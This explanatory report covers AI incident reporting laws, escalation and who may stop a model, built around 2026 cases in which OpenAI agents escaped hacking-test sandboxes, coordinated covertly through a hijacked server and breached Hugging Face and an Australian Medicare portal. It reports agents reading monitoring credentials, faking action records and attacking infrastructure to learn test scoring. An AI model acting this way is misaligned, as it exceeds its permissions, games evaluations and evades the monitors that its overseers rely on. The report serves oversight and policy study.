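# Reporting AI safety incidents to regulators, and who has the authority to act

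## What an AI safety incident is, who is told and who can act

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or could have caused harm but did not. Companies that train the most capable AI models must report the most serious of these events to the authorities in California and the European Union, and from 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois too. Someone has to notice an event before it can be reported, but that person may not be allowed to switch the system off or tell anyone outside the company.

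Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. They adopted a working definition that includes both harm events and near misses, and distinguished these from hazards, which are flaws that have not yet led to any event. A weakness in a model's safeguards is a hazard. If someone exploits it to attack a network, and fails only because the owner happened to install an update the night before, that is a near miss.

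The laws use much narrower classes, the "critical safety incident" in California and the "serious incident" in the EU, each with its own legal test. An event can get worldwide news coverage and still fall outside them. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Californian officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

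### Developers, agents and the main kinds of incident

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. California's act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of fine-tuning. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. New York uses the same two thresholds.

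An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. Misalignment is model behaviour that the developer did not intend or had forbidden. A misaligned agent may take harmful actions on somebody else's server, whereas a misaligned chatbot only produces text.

In many incidents, the model does roughly what a person asked, and the danger comes from that person. Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million financial scam and attacks with explosives that people planned with help from general-purpose AI.

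Theft of a model means theft of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring. For example, an intruder might use an employee's password to copy an unreleased model's weights to a server abroad. Under California's act, even this theft would be a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

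In one well-documented case, a model acted without permission. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data held by one public body, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

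### Who can receive a notice

A developer that decides to report an incident can tell an AI regulator, a cyber security agency, the police or the affected party, meaning the person or organisation outside the company whose systems or interests the incident affected. These recipients can act on the report in very different ways.

In the EU, the regulator is the AI Office, a body of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. EU officials may seek technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office is meant to request information first, then conduct its own evaluations if the answers are insufficient.

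American states have chosen other kinds of recipients. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must review them and may pass them on to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's reports go to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

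A cyber security agency provides technical help and can talk to both the affected organisation and the AI developer. In the Medicare case, the Australian Signals Directorate worked with Services Australia to understand the intrusion and contacted OpenAI's Australian team to find out what the agent had been doing.

Police can protect people in immediate danger. All three state laws give a developer 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, when an incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone. Police can also investigate crimes, but this is less useful when the intruder is software. The main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. In Australia,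 the federal police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news report reposted by Head Topics as *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The affected party has the least power over the developer, but it can do the most to limit the damage. It can fix the vulnerability, take a system offline and search its own logs for things the developer missed. On 15 September, the day its staff confirmed the vulnerability, Services Australia took the portal down within an hour of informing the Signals Directorate. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, so the portal stayed open for at least 34 days after the developer knew of the problem. Yet California's reporting section does not require anyone to tell the affected party.

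A recipient's powers also affect how much people will tell it. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet, so a voluntary channel run by the body that sets the fines will collect few reports. Australia plans to reduce this conflict by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

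Developers are not always the first to disclose an incident. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from AI firms. Cal OES must accept reports from the public but need not review them. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

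### Stopping the system and notifying outsiders

A decision right is the recognised power of a named person or body to make a given decision without asking anyone else. Stop authority is the decision right to pause or end a model's run, its training or its service to customers. The power to notify outsiders is a separate decision right, which a company can give to a different person.

A company may let the engineer on duty stop a test run but leave the decision to notify a government to executives and lawyers. Ending a test run takes one command, and the team can start again the next morning if the alarm was false, so the company loses little by trusting the engineer. The same isn't true of shutting down a service that customers pay for. A notice to a government is hard to take back and may bring questions, penalties and press coverage, which gives executives and lawyers a motive to keep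 that decision for themselves. As a result, an engineer might be allowed to stop an agent that broke into a server but not to tell the server's owner.

The power to report an incident is separate from the power to stop a model. A developer that has stopped its model must still report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting section contains no duty to halt anything and gives Cal OES no power to order a halt, so under that section a developer may leave its model running after filing a report. The duty to report falls on the "frontier developer", which is the company, and the company chooses which officer decides.

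The body that receives a report may also have no duty to act, or no authority over the system involved. In September 2026 OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that such a report does not oblige the Commission to take enforcement action. Services Australia could switch off its own portal but had no authority over OpenAI's agent.

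### Five intervals between the event and the response

The delay between an incident and an official response has five parts: detection, escalation, decision, delivery and triage. Escalation means passing a warning up to someone with more authority, and triage is the recipient's first sorting of the notice by how serious and urgent it is. A reporting clock, the time a law allows for reporting, usually covers only the middle of this sequence.

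Suppose a frontier developer's agent escapes control during a test, gets into a water company's systems and changes the dose of a chemical. Three people fall ill. The water company corrects the dose the same day and blames a faulty sensor. A month later, an engineer at the developer finds the intrusion in old logs and connects it with a local news story about the patients. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. If New York's act applies, the developer has 72 hours from the engineer's discovery, because that is when it learned enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred.

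| Interval | It ends when | Invented example | Is the 72-hour clock running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | someone at the developer notices the event | day 0 to day 30 | No |
| Escalation | the warning reaches someone who may decide to notify | day 30 to day 31 | Yes |
| Decision | that person decides | day 31 to day 32 | Yes |
| Delivery | someone at the recipient opens the notice | day 32 to day 36 (the developer files on day 33) | Until day 33 |
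| Triage | the recipient has judged the notice and handed it to someone who can act | day 36 to day 39 | No |

The developer has met its deadline, and the official response begins on day 39. The reporting period accounted for three of those days. A one-hour limit would have brought the response forward by about three days, but it would not have shortened the month it took to detect the incident.

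The start of the reporting period is open to argument. In California, it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word missing from the act's list of definitions. If discovery happens only once a company's lawyers have concluded that the event qualifies, then escalation and most of the decision fall outside the reporting period. New York's wording leaves less room for this, because knowing the facts is enough to start the 72 hours.

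The actual delays in the Medicare case were similar. OpenAI made an internal record of the break-in up to 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia 29 days after that. The email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check, and staff took four more days to confirm the vulnerability. Australia had no reporting deadline that applied to OpenAI. Its government has since agreed to consider mandatory reporting within set times, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report.

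### How the duties came about

Until 2025 Western developers mostly disclosed what they chose to. The major companies had published voluntary frameworks for managing severe risks, but California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The EU's duties for providers of such models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Radel-Cormann's *Early application of the AI Act* (2025). California came next. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, then convened a working group that laid the basis for SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National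 Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU rules on 2 August 2026, but for models that already existed when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still found no US federal law that clearly required a company to report that its AI had escaped.

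## Getting a warning to someone who can decide

When a model misbehaves, the first sign is often an automated alert, and several people may handle it before it reaches anyone who can stop the model or call a regulator. Typically, a monitoring program scans what agents do and flags anything suspicious. An on-call reviewer then checks whether the alert is genuine and rates its severity. If the severity is high, a response team works out what happened and contains the problem. The team then briefs an executive, who can commit the company to an expensive shutdown or a public statement.

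A warning can get lost along this route even if everyone follows the procedure. Suppose a monitor flags an agent at 2 a.m. for scanning an internal network. The reviewer sees that the agent is taking a hacking test, decides that scanning is normal for such tests, and rates the alert low. The monitor has worked and the reviewer has answered within ten minutes, but the executive who could have stopped the test never hears about it.

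### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's procedure is called the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company summarises it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI may learn of a potential incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the problem if necessary. OpenAI then addresses the root causes and may hold a retrospective. As part of the response, it checks whether any law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else.

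Staff sort an event before the company checks whether the law requires reporting it. If a reviewer dismisses the event at that first step, the people who know the reporting rules may never see it.

The published description has no severity levels or time limits, so an outsider can't tell how serious an event must be before an executive hears of it, or how quickly that should happen. It also doesn't identify who makes the decisions. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the description doesn't specify which plan applies when a model misbehaves by breaking into a computer system.

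The plan itself may contain such details, since a public summary can reasonably omit them. But in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to develop severity-based triggers for escalation, specify more exactly which teams must respond, and clarify who can make which decisions. These promises suggest that the plan had not already settled those matters for misbehaving models.

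### Three warnings before the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

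OpenAI's technical report is the main source on what its staff knew. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The account of who received which warning in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

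The first warning came in late May. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the public internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what it did next. The team could have opened an incident and asked the security staff to search the server for more messages. By then, the agents had been leaving each other notes for two weeks, and the attack was more than six weeks away.

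According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, some employees noticed the agents' collusion, but the people who ran incident response didn't learn what those employees had seen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff failed to notice the collusion for weeks.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, and kept those rights until 5 July.

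The on-call staff could have paused the run, but that alone might not have prevented the attack, because agents later rebuilt their message board on a freshly installed server. Telling the leaders of incident response what the staff had found would probably have helped more.

The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server offline. An alert followed the next day. Responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had taken over the server as an administrator. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the company that makes the software. These are sensible steps against an ordinary break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or see why communication between agents was significant. On-call staff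 had traced the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet. Whoever approved the restart could have waited until someone explained why the agents were attacking the server. They could also have required monitors that read the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI already used on many training runs but not on these tests.

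### From the attack to the announcement

OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone at the company noticed the attack while it was happening. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The first confirmed theft of information from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last timed entry for Hugging Face in OpenAI's chronology is at 00:54 on 13 July, about 44 hours later.

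At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but could not establish why. In its chronology, OpenAI doesn't connect the stoppage with any warning. Other agents continued for another day, until Hugging Face locked them out.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board for about two months, and independent researchers exposed this, according to Fortune (2026). The public first heard about both problems from outsiders.

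OpenAI could have searched its own logs for traffic to Hugging Face at that point. Its agents had taken over an internal server less than two weeks earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a customer who hears about a break-in at a supplier doesn't normally suspect itself. Hugging Face also found a clue in its investigation, the address of OpenAI's package server, though OpenAI's account doesn't make clear when.

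At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server, the alert that finally led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's cloud storage and took control of one of the machines that ran the server. To pause the tests before investigating, responders would have needed to know which tests to pause, and they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given test, agent or workload type.

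On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were likely involved. This was 55 days after the agents first got onto the internet in May.

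OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would oversee a review. Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model itself on 25 July.

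### Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide

OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack.

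OpenAI has set two 30-minute targets. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It gives no figures for how often it meets either target.

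If staff used both periods in full, an hour would pass between the alert and the pause. That is short compared with a 44-hour attack, but the agents did some damage in less time. If a monitor had raised an alert at the first theft, at 04:38 on 11 July, the pause would have come at 05:38. This would have been too late to stop the agents from posting live Hugging Face credentials to their message board, which they had done by 05:04. But it would have been ten and a half hours before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went on to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.

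The same rule would have helped on 19 July. A pause within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have stopped the runs before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to better catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. They might do worse on new kinds. The 30 minutes also start only once a monitor has detected the problem.

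Faster paging would not have helped with the first two warnings. In late May, the people who saw the problem were already OpenAI employees. On 27 June, responders correctly identified the source of the alert, then decided to let the run continue.

The expectation to pause could have changed that second decision. The port sweep was real, so responders could not have shown that the alert was false. But the expectation covers only the most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not be rated that severe. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had already occurred in May. The new protocol is also meant to cover problems that employees notice themselves, and to specify who may pause a run or approve its restart.

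### How many alerts people can review

A monitor that checks every run will mostly raise false alarms if real incidents are rare. Suppose there are N runs per day, R of which involve a real incident, and the monitor flags a share f of the harmless runs and a share d of the runs with real incidents. It then raises f × (N − R) + d × R alerts per day, where the first term is the number of false alarms.

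The numbers below are invented, because OpenAI's technical report gives no false alarm rate. Suppose a developer starts 50,000 runs a day, in line with the tens of thousands in METR's account, and five involve a real incident. Suppose also that each alert takes a reviewer half an hour. The developer can make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more real incidents.

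| False alarm rate | Real cases caught, out of 5 | Alerts per day | Alerts per real case | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 504 | 126 | 31.5 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 53 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 |

Suppose the developer chooses the most sensitive setting and keeps two reviewers on duty around the clock. That takes six shifts a day, in which the reviewers can check 96 alerts, leaving 408 unchecked after the first day. If they take the alerts in order, a real one that arrives at midnight will wait more than four days, over twice as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

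A severity rating can shorten the queue. If only one alert in 50 is serious enough to page someone, reviewers are paged about ten times a day, which they can easily handle. But if the rating wrongly puts a case like the port sweep of 27 June in the bottom group, nobody will look at it for days.

Someone who reviews alerts one by one will also miss that many agents have started misbehaving at once, which a simple count would show. In METR's data, 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of the first message, roughly two days before the attack. With the most sensitive setting, about 42 of them would have triggered an alert. In the invented example, a normal three-hour period produces about 63 false alarms, give or take about eight if they are independent of each other, so an extra 42 would be very unusual. But false alarms can also come in groups, for example when a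 broken test makes hundreds of agents behave strangely, so a jump in the count is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

### Automatic stops

The developer could instead let the monitor stop every run it flags. In the example, this would interrupt about 500 harmless runs a day, or 1% of the total. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, checking an alert costs $50. When a run costs less than $50 to repeat, stopping it automatically is cheaper than having someone check it, even before counting the harm from a real incident. For runs that cost $5,000 each, automatic stops would waste about $2.5 million a day, compared with about $25,000 for human review.

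A pause disrupts less work than a full stop if the agent can later continue from the same point. In the four-day queue above, a dangerous agent keeps running until a reviewer gets to it. An automatic pause would prevent this, but it would also leave harmless agents idle during the wait, which costs the company money but doesn't hurt anyone outside it.

Automatic stops are hardest to use in hacking tests, where this incident happened. The agents are supposed to attack software, so a monitor that looks for attacks would flag far more than 1% of harmless runs. If it stopped every flagged run, the developer would underestimate what its model can do. The monitor would have to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else, which is roughly the distinction that the on-call staff failed to act on in June.

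Agents may also interfere with the monitor. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions, though all the cases it found were small. OpenAI found no case where such tampering changed the logs its monitors read. Even so, an automatic stop is reliable only if the agents it controls can't access it.

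Even so, human review worked poorly in this incident. People let the run continue on 27 June and took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. For severe alerts in runs that can resume later, an automatic pause seems the better default. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the paged staff don't respond within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

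Someone would still have to decide when a paused run may continue. With 500 harmless pauses a day, reviewers would get used to approving restarts and might also approve the few dangerous runs in the same queue.

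## Who inside a company may stop a model or a training run

Developers' published policies often don't identify who may order a model stopped, and finding that person can take much longer than carrying out the order. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

People inside a company can have different roles in deciding whether to stop a model or training run. An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision-maker can ignore. A decision-maker can order the work to stop or continue. Someone with a veto can block an activity even if everyone else wants it to go ahead.

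Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model in training has learned to hide its mistakes. If she is only an adviser, training continues while her manager considers her memo. If she has a veto over the next stage of training, she can block that stage, but the current one may run to its end. She can end the run immediately only if she has stop authority.

### OpenAI's chief executive has the final decision

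OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy on severe risks from its most capable models, sets out fairly clearly who decides on launches. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews evidence on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision.

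OpenAI's advisory group depends on the leaders it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms and pick the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. A recommendation to halt a major training run would be hard to describe that way.

The board can reverse a decision or require a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. These powers are the framework's strongest check on the chief executive, but the board uses them after the decision has been made. If an agent does its damage overnight and the committee first hears of the problem days later, the committee can't prevent the damage.

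If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the advisory group to fast-track a report, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The fast-track rule has no deadline and doesn't authorise anyone to pause the model while the chair and leadership talk.

A stricter rule applies to models at the framework's highest capability level, "Critical". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for these models during development as well as at release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches that level. But leadership also makes the final decision on whether a model has reached it, after receiving the advisory group's recommendation.

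OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name anyone with the power to order a stop. It refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on governance, but that appendix is mostly about launches. The newer framework does list seven officers and bodies who may propose changes to its own text, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer.

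The same document makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the Irish board could halt a training run in the United States. Both frameworks specify who approves a launch, but not whether an on-call engineer may end a training run.

### Twelve frameworks, one risk officer

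Other developers have left similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises the people who do this work. The paper gives quotations and reasoning for each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

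The researchers found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what they would do. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

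OpenAI is a partial exception to the finding about final decisions, because its framework names the chief executive as the person who makes them. The framework still has a gap in emergencies, when the chief executive may be asleep or not yet aware of the problem.

These scores are based on published documents, so they miss any good internal rules a company may have but hasn't published. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by a team that included one of them, Siméon Campos. A company that manages risk in a different but effective way could score badly.

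The gap between the median company and the industry's best practice was largest in governance. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Developers can write down who may stop a run without a technical breakthrough, and they can borrow the wording from a competitor or another industry.

Vague wording may also protect a company legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework requires a named officer to pause training under certain conditions, a regulator can check whether the officer did, but a promise that the company "may consider" a pause is very hard to break.

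The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together determined whether safeguards were sufficient. If both had to agree, either could in effect veto a model. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council to approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. That wording left open which body had the final decision, and the framework named no individual who could stop a training run.

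### Which decisions OpenAI promised to assign

OpenAI has promised to clarify decision rights, and its technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists five kinds of decision the promise covers: pausing or terminating the affected activity, isolating systems, imposing containment measures, coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate", and approving restoration. The list doesn't assign any of them to anyone.

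On 27 June, according to the report, the on-call staff "advised" that the test run didn't have to stop. The report doesn't make clear whether they had the authority to decide or someone else could have overruled them. If they were only advisers, perhaps nobody realised it was their job to decide.

Splitting up the decisions makes sense because different people may be best placed to make them. The researcher who runs a test can end it, but may have no access to the package server that its agents have taken over. An infrastructure engineer can disconnect that server from the network, but may not know which experiments depend on it. Somebody who has time to investigate the cause should approve any restart, and neither the researcher nor the engineer has that time in the first hour.

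OpenAI also plans to set severity thresholds for misalignment during training. Depending on how serious the behaviour is, staff would contain it immediately, correct it while training continues, or fix it before the next run. Written thresholds like these make it easier for a junior employee to stop a run, because she doesn't have to defend the decision as her personal judgement.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) addresses the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts to the safety, security and research teams together, without putting anyone in charge. Each team might therefore wait for another to act. If the teams disagree, the rule favours a pause, because they have to rule the alert out "conclusively". It would be safer to name the person on each shift who gives the command to pause.

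OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

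Several senior leaders should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training. These leaders might include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of a run should also be held accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

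This is a large change from a framework in which the chief executive can proceed without the advisory group. Suppose, for illustration, that any of three reviewers can veto a run, and that each would wrongly block 5% of safe runs and wrongly approve 30% of dangerous ones. If they judge independently, all three would approve only 2.7% of dangerous runs, but at least one would block about 14% of safe runs, nearly three times as many as a single reviewer would.

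In practice the reviewers would read the same safety case and could all miss the same flaw, so the benefit would be smaller. A veto is also less useful if the chief executive can override it or replace the person who holds it. It works better at the start of a run than in an emergency partway through, when three executives would not have time to read a long document.

For emergencies, OpenAI's guidelines recommend automatic pauses when alerts go unanswered. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI presented them as its current thinking and expected to revise them.

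By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The word "may" makes the group's review optional, and the sentence doesn't identify who makes the determinations.

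### How quickly companies stopped in 2026

Companies stopped models or training runs in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. The table gives the time from trigger to stop in four cases. The times for the later three are less certain because the companies announced those stops without giving exact times.

| What stopped | Trigger | Time from trigger to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test runs | security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes until the first stops |
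| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | probably OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | 2 days |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents were involved | probably 15 days or less |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | an agent's contact with a public chatbot on 20 September | 7 days or less |

OpenAI had already paused access to one model by the time it discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how some of the company's staff had been using a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. This was a healthy process because only a few people were using the model, they noticed the problem, and someone acted on it before the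 model reached customers.

After the Hugging Face discovery, OpenAI immediately paused every frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed with workloads that did not yet meet the new requirements. This rule makes the team justify starting a run, whereas normally someone has to justify stopping it.

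Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations from 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to look at its own tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that an industry review after the Hugging Face attack found similar episodes with models built by Anthropic and Meta.

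Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Halting some evaluations is a much smaller step than pausing training, so the two positions are compatible. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. If a company doesn't link a pause to a particular event, outsiders can't measure how quickly it reacted.

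OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August, citing both the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune.

OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause began, but described it in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack and three days before it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. In that case leadership, to its credit, paused training on preliminary evidence, before any formal finding. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

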